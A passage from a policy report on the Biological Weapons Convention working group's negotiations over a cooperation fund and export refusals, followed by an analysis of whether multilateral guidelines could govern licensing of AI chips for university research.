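The working group had to turn that decision into a body with members, money and rules. It has met in Geneva since 2023, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Delegates have spent much of their time on individual phrases. The phrases they accepted or rejected are a good guide to how far exporters and importers can agree in writing about refused exports.

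### A mandate to recommend, by consensus

The parties asked the group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" to strengthen the convention (United Nations, 2026). They listed seven topics, among them cooperation under Article X, compliance and verification, and national laws. The cooperation mechanism and a second new body, which would follow advances in science, were in addition to these topics. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, quotes a further condition that the group's measures should support research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts". Importers can cite this condition against export controls, and exporters can answer that they would sell less without controls.

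The group can only recommend measures to a conference of the parties, which decides whether to adopt them. The next review conference is due in 2027. The group works by consensus, so one delegation can block its final report. In December 2025 Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, the group's chair since 2024, began rejecting any amendment that only one delegation supported, saying that consensus was "not a veto". He cannot, however, overrule a single delegation that rejects the report itself.

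Delegates colour a passage yellow when they agree on it informally and green when they agree on it in a formal meeting. Even green text is provisional, because if the parties do not adopt the whole report, no delegation is bound by the parts it accepted. A delegation therefore risks little by accepting a paragraph, and a high share of green text can make a final agreement look closer than it is.

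### A fund run by two committees

Suppose that the vaccine institute in the previous section still wants its 500-litre fermenter, but that it lacks the money rather than the licence. Under the design on which delegations largely agree, its government would submit a project. A steering group of about 20 states would choose projects each year and manage the money. An advisory group open to all parties would oversee both the steering group and the fund. (The number is not quite settled, since Australia spoke of 25 members in August 2026.)

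The money would come from voluntary contributions. Some states had wanted assessed contributions, which every party must pay on a fixed scale, because voluntary ones vary from year to year. South Africa said its financial rules made an assessed contribution easier to pay than a voluntary one. Opponents pointed out that assessed contributions would have developing countries paying towards their own assistance. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. An assessed budget would also need consensus, and CBW Events expected that to keep the sum low.

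The convention has little money of its own. In 2025 its secretariat estimated that 20 days of talks a year on verification would cost about $600,000, which CBW Events put at roughly 30 per cent of the annual budget. The whole budget is therefore about

$600,000 / 0.30 = $2 million

or slightly more than the assumed price of São Paulo's 64 H100s. The fund can buy equipment only if donors are generous, and donors want some say in return. In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates discussed letting a state observe the steering group if it gave more than 10 per cent of the fund's annual target. For donors other than states the threshold was 20 per cent. If the target were $1 million, a government would have to give over $100,000 and a foundation over $200,000.

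By August Meyer was calling this "I pay, I go", according to an unofficial automatic transcript from the United Nations. He imagined somebody in the middle of the Amazon forest who had something to contribute but no money, and so no right to attend. France replied that observers would have no power to decide anything. Samoa wanted states outside the steering group to be able to attend and speak, since small states may lack the staff to join the group but will have projects under its review. Russia, South Korea, Sweden and Australia feared that a small working body would turn into another meeting of everyone. France then offered to let observers make written submissions without speaking, which Australia could accept but Russia could not.

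Donors also wanted recipients to pay part of a project's cost, so that they would keep it going after the donors left. Many recipients said that even a small charge would keep them from taking part. In February an Indian diplomat consulted the delegations about this, and they then adopted a paragraph on it.

None of this affects licences. If the fund paid for the fermenter, the exporting state could still refuse to license its export. The mechanism would help with costs, as free computing time would help a university in Nairobi, but it would not secure the licence that São Paulo needs.

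### Why the mechanism would not review refusals

One paragraph in the draft went further and would have had the mechanism study obstacles to cooperation, "consider and assess denials" of transfers, and recommend ways to prevent them. When it came up on 18 August 2026, Australia asked to delete it. According to the United Nations transcript, the Australian delegate argued that the mechanism should not review sovereign decisions and that "an approval system is not robust without the option to deny". The delegate added that a denial concerns the end user rather than the country. Canada said that the convention is not an export control regime. The Netherlands could accept a study of obstacles but not an assessment of denials.

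Cuba replied that the paragraph concerned peaceful uses, and that nobody could analyse cooperation under Article X without looking at what prevents it. Belarus saw no conflict between the paragraph and the sovereign rights of states. Iran wanted the paragraph strengthened.

Cuba is right that a mechanism that ignores refusals will have an incomplete picture of cooperation. But to judge a refusal that concerns one end user, the mechanism would need access to the supplier's evidence, which the binding panel proposed in the 1990s would have had. A general discussion of obstacles would not require that access, which may be why the Dutch could accept one.

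Exporters can keep a power of review out of the text by withholding consensus. They are also among the likely donors, and a committee that depends on donations is badly placed to judge its donors. Even if the paragraph survived, it might achieve little. If the advisory group had to decide by consensus, the state that had refused the fermenter could block any finding against itself. Delegates have not settled how far the new bodies should work by consensus. CBW Events noted that, in an earlier debate on verification, the strongest supporters of consensus included states that had recently blocked it.

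The parties plan to discuss compliance separately, in a new working group on verification. Some delegations wanted verification to cover all provisions of the convention, including Article X. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. In August a Dutch diplomat won agreement on several items for the group's agenda. Their wording follows Article I and covers banned activities, agents and toxins, and equipment. An institute that believed a supplier had broken Article X would have no obvious way to complain there.

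Reporting was easier to accept. The draft encourages parties to tell the advisory group every two years how they carry out Article X. Delegates still spent much of a morning on this, because the English text from the 2011 review conference had said "biannually", which can mean twice a year, and India wanted to quote it accurately. The reports would give the advisory group something to discuss, but the parties have mostly ignored the same encouragement since 2011.

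### December 2024 to February 2026

On 8 December 2024, Meyer proposed a draft decision to create the mechanism and the other new body at a special conference in 2025, without waiting for agreement on everything else. Russia blocked the plan on the session's second-to-last evening by announcing an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share. The session ended without even a procedural report.

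Thirty-nine states, including the United States, then sponsored a paper giving their own reading. None was from Africa or Latin America, where many of the fund's likely users are. This does not show that those regions opposed the plan, since CBW Events reports that many other delegations wanted it to continue.

Guthrie considers Russia's objection procedural and Iran's usual objections substantive. Iran has long said that the group should treat all parts of its mandate equally. A state that expects others to leave its priorities until last has good reason to insist on a single package, but doing so delays the fund for countries that want it now.

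In July 2025 Meyer circulated a "rolling text", a single draft meant to focus discussion and lead to wording everyone could accept. It proposed an education network on biosecurity, a network of laboratories for partnerships and training, and a fellowship programme. He left out the two new bodies and handled them in parallel. Delegations received the proposals well that August but repeated their old positions on sanctions and export controls.

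By December 2025 the text was a 29-page draft report, which delegates read paragraph by paragraph. They had just reached the top of page 21 when they ran out of time on the Friday. CBW Events (2025) reports that they could not adopt a final report and arranged to meet again in February. About half of the text was green. Russia had spoken more often than anyone else, and Guthrie, who was in the room, could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was stalling.

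The group met for the extra week in February 2026, using time planned for August. During that week, the share of text that delegates had agreed formally or informally rose from about 60 to 75 per cent, according to CBW Events. They provisionally accepted four linked paragraphs that dealt partly with merging the little-used database of requests and offers into a single portal. Meyer warned that most of the remaining text required political choices that clearer wording would not settle.

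### What delegates accepted on transfers in August 2026

At the start of the August session, Meyer set aside the subjects on which he saw no early agreement: the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting of parties and, from the second day, unilateral coercive measures. He asked India, later joined by Norway, to look for wording on coercive measures. One facilitator described "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". The facilitators worked by reusing language that states had already accepted at review conferences or in the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

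It partly worked. On Friday 21 August the meeting accepted an opening that recalls what earlier review conferences had understood about restrictions on transfers that are inconsistent with the convention. It also accepted a first clause urging parties to ensure that the convention's implementation "avoids hampering" their economic or technological development and peaceful cooperation. Meyer read both passages aloud, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record. Both refer to "restrictions and/or limitations", which can cover sanctions as well as a refused licence, and neither uses the term "unilateral coercive measures".

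The next clause calls on parties to keep their national rules on transfers consistent with the convention. It stalled over two bracketed additions, one naming Article X and the other export control systems. Britain and Japan joined the United States, France and Germany in opposing the reference to Article X. Meyer agreed with them, saying that singling out one article diminishes the others. Belarus replied that the words "inter alia" put Article X on the same legal level as the other articles.

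India said that everyone in the small group could accept the reference to Article X, but that they had found no common wording on export control systems. South Korea could consider the first addition but not the second. National rules on transfers already include export controls, so naming them would hardly widen the clause. But it would make clear whose rules the parties had in mind, which exporters may have wanted to avoid.

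South Africa suggested accepting the undisputed half of the clause and leaving the bracketed text for later. Iran refused and proposed its own paragraph on Article III instead. It also held back a paragraph under which parties would regularly discuss opportunities for cooperation and obstacles to it.

Iran had complained about obstacles for decades, but its delegate responded to that paragraph only by saying that the section had to be a package and that questions remained. Iran may have been withholding its agreement to trade later for paragraphs that the other side resisted. It may also have disliked giving opportunities the same standing as obstacles, which Australia had insisted on.

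Exporters accepted few new commitments. The phrase about hampering development comes from Article X of the convention. A supplier that refuses to export a fermenter because it fears a weapons programme will say that its refusal is consistent with the convention, and the text assigns no one to challenge that claim. Licensing officers in Canberra or Ottawa would not have to change any form, deadline or criterion.

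The parties accepted similar wording on transfers in 2011, but the same governments had the same complaint fifteen years later. The August text shows which wording diplomats can accept. Showing that suppliers behaved differently afterwards would require comparing the licences they granted and refused before and after, and the parties have not agreed to publish those figures.

### The dispute over the fund's donors

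Delegations were less evenly divided over funding. The draft would let the fund accept gifts from donors other than states, including UN agencies, regional organisations, foundations, universities and companies. More than twenty delegations spoke in favour, and only the United States objected. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate warned of outside pressure on the mechanism and said that gifts from "multi-billion dollar corporations" would create "massive conflicts of interest".

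A company that sells laboratory equipment could have an interest in which laboratories the fund equips, but the draft already included a safeguard. States would approve each of these gifts through a written procedure, and a gift would go ahead only if no party objected, so the United States could have blocked any donor it distrusted. It would have had to object to that donor by name, perhaps in front of the country whose laboratory was waiting for the money. That would be more awkward than a general ban, but it would leave the fund with far more money.

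A ban would also exclude the European Union, which is not a party to the convention. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the EU could not pay in. Canada called the removal of all other donors "completely unacceptable". CBW Events thought the American position, which the delegation did not explain at first, looked like a change of national policy. Canada and South Africa led talks on a compromise, and somebody proposed splitting the paragraph in two, but delegates had not reached agreement when the session ended.

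The table shows who spoke on each side of the three disputes in August, as far as the automatic transcripts identify the speakers.

| Disputed wording | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism assesses refused transfers | Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Niger, Togo | Australia, United States, Canada, Japan, Spain, Netherlands |
| National transfer rules to be consistent with the convention, naming Article X | Iran, Cuba, China, Belarus | United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Mali, Democratic Republic of the Congo |
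| The fund accepts donors other than states | More than 20 delegations, including Canada, Ireland, Niger, Pakistan, Algeria and Colombia | United States |

Countries aligned differently depending on the question. Niger and Togo agreed with Iran about refusals, while Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo agreed with the United States about Article X. Russia, which had stopped the mechanism in 2024, was ready to accept the paragraph on donors as it stood. A developing country that wanted the fund to open had reason that week to be annoyed with both the United States and Iran.

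### The last session

By the secretariat's count, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow after August. In a draft of 33 pages, its length in December 2025, the rest would fill about

33 × 0.065 ≈ 2 pages

but those two pages include the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, the clause on transfer rules and the fund's donors. As of early December 2026 the last session has not opened, and its outcome is unknown.

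Guthrie notes in CBW Events that negotiators often make their final compromises only when time has almost run out, and that other talks have failed because too much was left to the last few days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement. Agreement depends largely on Iran and Russia, the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one.

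If the group agrees, the parties still have to adopt its report at the 2027 review conference, where they could reopen the text. Meyer has suggested writing some of the decisions so that they can take effect there at once, because the next conference is not due until 2032.

Guthrie doubts that many parties would pay for four more years of talks if the working group fails. Individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would be better, and he considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, the obvious choice. The Protocol has no counterpart to Article X, the promise of exchange in the Biological Weapons Convention. That promise would remain in force, but governments that want access would have less to bargain with, since the others could work on protection against biological weapons without their participation.

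## Whether multilateral guidelines could work for AI

Diplomats in Geneva had an existing promise of exchange to argue over. For AI chips, governments would have to write one, and they would probably agree more easily on how to handle a licence application than on when to grant it. Such guidelines would not be legally binding, but a university in São Paulo could learn from them what to expect once a seller has applied to send it 64 H100s.

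### What guidelines could contain

Many exporting countries already publish the criteria they apply. EU members must judge arms exports by common, legally binding criteria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also publishes its guidelines. In June 2026 Britain explained the evidence behind its decision to extend an open licence to Singapore, South Korea, Chile and Uruguay. The licence lets any registered exporter ship many dual-use goods without a separate application. National Law Review's *The UK’s New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licene* (2026) reports that British officials had reviewed their past decisions and found that they consistently approved exports to these countries.

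Five months later BIS named Singapore among five countries where it considered the risk of diversion unacceptable. Both governments may be right, since the British licence covers dual-use goods in general and BIS was concerned with AI chips. But Brazil can see what kind of record might get it onto the British list, and it would like the same information about getting off the American one. The United States would probably resist fixed criteria, because they would limit the Secretary of Commerce's freedom to add countries.

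American regulations already require BIS to tell an applicant why it intends to refuse an application and what changes might save it, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant is usually the exporter, so a university buyer learns only what the seller passes on. Guidelines could ask governments to notify the buyer as well and to choose a reason from a short list, such as missing documents, an unverified user, a risk of resale, or confidential information. An honest university could then correct its documents. Intelligence agencies would object even to this, because a buyer given "confidential information" as the reason would learn that it may be under surveillance.

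The United States also has a time limit, generally 90 days, although the clock stops while officials wait for certain checks. In South Korea, if a foreign buyer wants to resell Korean goods or pass them on abroad, the exporter must first consult the licensing authority, and Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) notes that the rules set no fixed timeline for this important step. Understaffed licensing offices in any country would resist deadlines. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would also alarm security officials, while automatic refusal would not help applicants. Guidelines could instead require a senior official to take over a late case and give the applicant a new date.

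A threshold below which research needs no licence sounds like the simplest element, because it is only a number. The United States had one for small orders until November 2026, when BIS abolished it. The thresholds that remain on national lists concern the power of each chip, and even these differ. The main American threshold is a TPP of 4,800, though the list also covers some chips below it. South Korea has used 6,000 since September 2026, according to Yulchon. The EU also uses 6,000, but National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that in November it added data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres, it is

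5,000 / 800 = 6.25

so the chip is on the American and European lists but below the Korean threshold. If the same chip had an area of 850 square millimetres, its density would be 5.88 and it would drop off the European list too. An H100 is far above all three thresholds, so the differences do not affect São Paulo. None of the lists states how many H100s a university may have before anyone needs to worry, and officials who fear weapons design would resist setting such a number, since that work may need few chips.

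Members of the Australia Group consult one another before one approves a sale that another has refused. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, members only have to notify one another after approving such a sale, and only for more sensitive dual-use items. Neither group provides for a similar consultation with the buyer's government. Exporting states would resist anything that looked like an appeal, and the Australia Group (2026) repeated in June that its members keep sovereign control over licensing. An exporting state would still have that control if it met the buyer's government, listened, answered what it could and then made its own decision.

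The last element is reporting, which governments promise more readily than they deliver. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons, must report their exports and imports every year, yet reporting remains low, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026). Detailed reporting is possible even for a large exporter, since the EU publishes detailed figures on its own arms exports, for which its members issued more than 31,000 licences in 2024. For AI chips, a useful report would give the number of research applications from each country, the number refused and the median wait. Companies would worry about revealing their customers, particularly in countries with only one or two applications, but governments could combine the figures for those countries. Some governments would still complain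 about the work. At the August 2026 session on biological weapons, delegates questioned how burdensome even voluntary reporting would be, according to CBW Events.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

In theory, the Wassenaar Arrangement is the obvious place to agree on such guidelines. It already covers dual-use goods, and it publishes licensing advice as well as control lists. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads the group's secretariat, counts 25 texts on best practice and related procedures. Molnár also calls the group's lists "a public good" that any country may use, and says the group holds regular talks with 45 countries outside it. A text on research licences would fit easily among the existing best-practice texts. Members might also accept it more readily than a new control, since best-practice texts do not oblige them to license anything.

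However, the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia is one of its 42 members. Russia was included deliberately. The arrangement succeeded COCOM, through which Western allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's members began negotiating the new group in November 1993, after a decision to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many members have been trying to restrict that access. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), by the law firm Akin, says Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the control list since the invasion. The trade journal WorldECR (2024) cites a prediction that Russia will neither leave nor vote for its own removal.

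The Wassenaar Arrangement's members still agree on some things. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the group's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement's list of changes does not mention AI chips, although the US Bureau of Industry and Security planned in 2023 to submit its controls to the group. Wassenaar's list does cover some fast computers, using an older measure of performance, but the EU had to adopt its own entries for AI chips without the group's consensus.

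South Korea chairs the next plenary, which is due in Vienna in December 2026 and will mark the group's thirtieth anniversary. Even if members agreed on a chip entry, it would not specify how they should treat universities. The group's membership is also odd for this purpose. Malta and Luxembourg belong, but Taiwan, where factories make most of NVIDIA's advanced chips, does not. Neither do Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia, Singapore and China, so the governments with most reason to want better treatment of importers could not vote for it.

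### Chip-producing states

States that want common controls have begun to bypass Russia's veto. EU members accepted commitments on AI chips and other technologies in May 2025 and again in April 2026, and the European Commission then wrote them into EU law. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes the first update as a way around the veto. Norway, which is outside the EU, adopts the EU list in its own regulations, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

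South Korea has probably joined the same effort. Its new chip entry has the same threshold of 6,000 and a number in the 500 series, which the EU uses for items adopted outside the four multilateral groups. Yulchon attributes the entry to decisions by those groups, but this is hard to reconcile with the EU's account.

These governments have coordinated without Russia, but so far only on what to control. A government that joins learns which chips need a licence, but importers get no assurance about deadlines or reasons. In December 2025 the United States started another group with Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI whose first signatories included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. BIS nevertheless added Singapore to the countries that need a chip licence eleven months later.

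### The United Nations

The United Nations has two AI bodies in which importers take part on equal terms. One is a scientific panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to companies, researchers and all governments. The panel published a preliminary report a week before the first Dialogue, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The panel can give governments common evidence and would be a good body to measure how licences affect research in Brazil and Argentina, but it cannot negotiate rules.

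The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Computing power came up repeatedly. Senegal's digital minister warned that inequality would grow if access to technology stayed concentrated, according to Mwebantu's *Global AI governance* (2026). Speakers in the session Senegal co-chaired pointed to gaps in data centres, reliable electricity and skills. In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most other groups ranked safety first.

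The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found that views were converging. One is that unequal computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and benefit from AI, so investment and "access to relevant technologies and resources" are essential. None of the four mentions export controls. The United States and Cuba could both accept the sentence about access, because it does not specify whether a government should support access by paying for a data centre or by granting an export licence.

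EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, is more hopeful. It finds that the delegations were divided over human rights and offered little on security. It argues that the one theme that could produce commitments is universal access to AI technology, with the ability to set conditions for that access. That comes close to access in exchange for safeguards, but the Dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027, would first have to become more specific. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that linking existing initiatives could strengthen the collective position of countries other than the United States and China, though it could not counter those two countries' technological dominance.

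Countries also participate less equally than their formal representation suggests. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, one speaker cited the panel's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. A ministry with one official for all digital policy can send that person to a meeting in Geneva, but it will struggle to spend two years negotiating the wording of a licensing guideline.

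### China's proposed organisation and the talks with Washington

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. He spoke of chip shortages and limits on the exchange of talent, and said that China would share its experience and products. China cannot license exports of the H100, so membership would not solve the São Paulo university's problem, but it might bring open models, training and Chinese chips.

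The members could also adopt licensing guidelines. Other governments would have a reason to take these seriously if China first applied them to its own exports of germanium and rare earths. The United States has rejected global governance of AI and would probably stay out, in which case guidelines adopted in Shanghai would not cover the most important exporter.

The US and Chinese governments also talk directly. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two states can reach an agreement more quickly than 42 can, and these two control much of the AI technology that other countries want to import.

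But the weeks that followed were not encouraging. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that on 19 October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations, and a week later it published draft rules that would let it cut off trade with foreign firms it accuses of stealing Chinese secrets. BIS issued its remote-access rule in November. Governments can exchange warnings about accidents during such disputes, as Cold War rivals did with their hotline, but they are less likely to give up control over exports. If they did strike a bargain over chips, it might also ignore other countries. For example, a hospital in Kinshasa would gain nothing if Washington traded H200s for rare earths.

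### Conditions for agreement

Export rules are easier to agree on when only a few states supply the goods, as is the case with AI for now. An agreement among the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would cover nearly all advanced chips made outside China. But the United States can already control most of that supply alone, so it has little need for one.

Buyers also need something to offer, and in AI some have much more than others. In November 2025 China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year. BIS also suspended for a year its rule extending restrictions to companies owned by firms on the Entity List, and the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) gives 9 November 2026 as the end of that suspension. China obtained relief because American factories need its metals. Malaysia and Singapore can offer data-centre inspections and customs records on re-exported chips,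 which would help BIS address a danger it has evidence of, but Kenya has much less to bargain with.

Even a strong bargaining position may not be enough to secure an agreement on access. World Health Organization members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes and receive access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Developing countries have more leverage in these talks than most chip importers have, because drug companies need their samples. Yet nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an agreement on the annex, according to the Austrian site News.at, and negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027.

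Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously. If they can, nobody will know which company owes a benefit to whom. Postponing the annex also delays the main agreement, because countries need the annex before they can consider signing. AI negotiators would risk the same delay if they left refusals to a later annex.

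The third condition is that each side can check what the other does. This would be hard for AI if the guidelines promised access for peaceful research, because officials cannot tell a project's purpose from a training run. Procedural guidelines would be easier to check, since anyone can see whether a government has published its criteria, and applicants know how long they waited for an answer. This is a good reason to begin with procedure, even though advocates of access as a right would consider it too little.

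Finally, no single state should be able to block the result. If each member of a group had a 2 per cent chance of blocking a text, and each decided independently, the chance that nobody blocked it would be

- 0.98⁵ ≈ 90 per cent for five chip-producing states;
- 0.98⁴² ≈ 43 per cent for Wassenaar;
- 0.98¹⁹³ ≈ 2 per cent for all members of the United Nations.

Governments do not decide independently, and Russia's chance of blocking a chip control is well above 2 per cent, but a block still becomes more likely as more governments have to agree. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no member has a formal veto. The United States can still ignore the result, though, and guidelines for AI chips without the United States would leave out most of the trade. AI does badly on this condition in every forum.

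### Why guidelines might fail, and what modest ones could do

A sceptic would argue that the United States restricts chips partly to stay ahead of China in computing, and that fair procedure does not serve that aim. If officials think a Chinese climate model narrows the US lead, publishing their criteria will make the refusal clearer but will not prevent it.

American rules also change faster than diplomats can negotiate guidelines. At the start of 2026 BIS still had Cambodia in Country Group D:5, although the State Department had in effect ended the arms embargo the previous November. Mondaq's *Bureau Of Industry And Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026) explains that BIS took the country out of the group in February, after a trade agreement between Cambodia and the United States. Scientists in Phnom Penh therefore fall outside the November limits on renting by D:5 customers,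 through no action of their own. They probably still need a licence to buy chips, because Cambodia stayed in another restricted group, D:1. Guidelines that took two years to negotiate might refer to country groups and thresholds that BIS had already replaced.

This argument is stronger against guidelines that name particular chips or countries than against guidelines on procedure. A duty to answer within 60 days makes sense whatever is on the list. The complaint that guidelines bind only the willing is harder to answer. The exporting governments most willing to give reasons are probably those that refuse least, and a government that wants to refuse for commercial reasons can comply with the text by citing national security.

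Still, much of researchers' frustration comes from uncertainty, which benefits nobody in Washington. If the university in São Paulo knew it would have an answer within 60 days, it could budget about $230,000 to rent chips in the meantime, at the price assumed earlier, or choose to rent for the whole project. Without a deadline, it cannot compare the two options. Guidelines could also protect orders that a university has already placed. South Korea's amendment had no transitional period, so exporters had to reassess chips that had not needed a licence the day before.

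Modest guidelines could also reduce refusals that no government intended. The five universities that wanted to rent 200 H100s for a disease model would have paid $360,000. If the cloud company's profit is 5 per cent, it makes $18,000 (the profit and legal fees here are invented). If its lawyers charge $25,000 to check the consortium against the rules, it loses $7,000 on honest customers, so it turns them away. A clear threshold and a standard form for universities might reduce the legal bill to $2,000, and the company would accept the contract. A body that reviewed official refusals would never hear of this case, because no official refused anything.

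### Three routes

The first route is a universal text, negotiated at the United Nations. The Arms Trade Treaty was negotiated this way. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. It now has 118 parties, but the United States signed it without ratifying it, and Russia never signed. The Assembly could also adopt a text on AI chips by vote if a few states blocked consensus, but the United States, the most important exporter, would probably not join. Judging by the Assembly's votes so far, its members would agree more readily on money and training than on licences. Money and training would help universities in Nairobi more than universities in São Paulo.

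A code among suppliers could start with the governments that already coordinate their chip lists. They would add promises about deadlines, reasons and small research orders, and offer them to any country that met published terms, such as controlling its own re-exports and admitting inspectors to large data centres. BIS tried something related in September 2024, when it created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. At a panel in February 2026, Bella Wilkinson argued that universal consensus on AI was out of reach but that coalitions could align on particular issues, and that countries with few resources might pool their computing (Digital Watch, *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, 2026). These countries could then apply for chips as one buyer and have more influence than a single university.

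Suppliers might write terms that suited themselves and then change them, as India complained in 2011 that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had done. A code is open to everyone only if any country that meets the terms can join without a further vote. Existing members would dislike that rule because it would stop them from keeping out a country for political reasons. They might accept it if they could suspend a member that broke the terms.

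The last route, which needs no negotiation, is for one government to write a research exemption into its own law and for others to copy it, as Norway copies the EU list. An exemption has spread like this before. Wassenaar's general note on technology excludes published information and basic scientific research from its controls, and members have carried this into national law, which is partly why scientists in different countries can exchange results without a licence. That exemption covers knowledge, and a version for hardware would need limits. It might let a degree-granting university receive up to 2 million TPP a year, or about 126 H100s, if the chips stayed on campus and the university reported its total each year. Someone would also have to verify that the universities were real, because a smuggler with 100 fake ones could collect 12,600 chips a year.

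| Route | University in São Paulo | University in Nairobi | University in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal text | Could quote it, but would still need a licence | Might receive money or training | Could quote it |
| Suppliers' code | Quicker and better explained decisions, or no licence if Brazil met the terms | Some protection if BIS later restricted Kenya | Probably excluded |
| Copied exemption | Could buy its 64 chips without a licence | No change now, but cover if BIS later restricted Kenya | Excluded unless the exemption reached D:5 countries |

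The exemption would help researchers in São Paulo soonest, but it is also the easiest to lose, since the government that wrote it could repeal it on its own. Different countries' versions may also diverge, as their chip thresholds have. If the EU or South Korea adopted the exemption first, that would not be enough to allow the export of an H100, because American controls can still apply to a shipment that local rules permit, as Yulchon warns exporters in South Korea. BIS would therefore have to adopt it first, and it is taking comments on its November rule until 19 January 2027.
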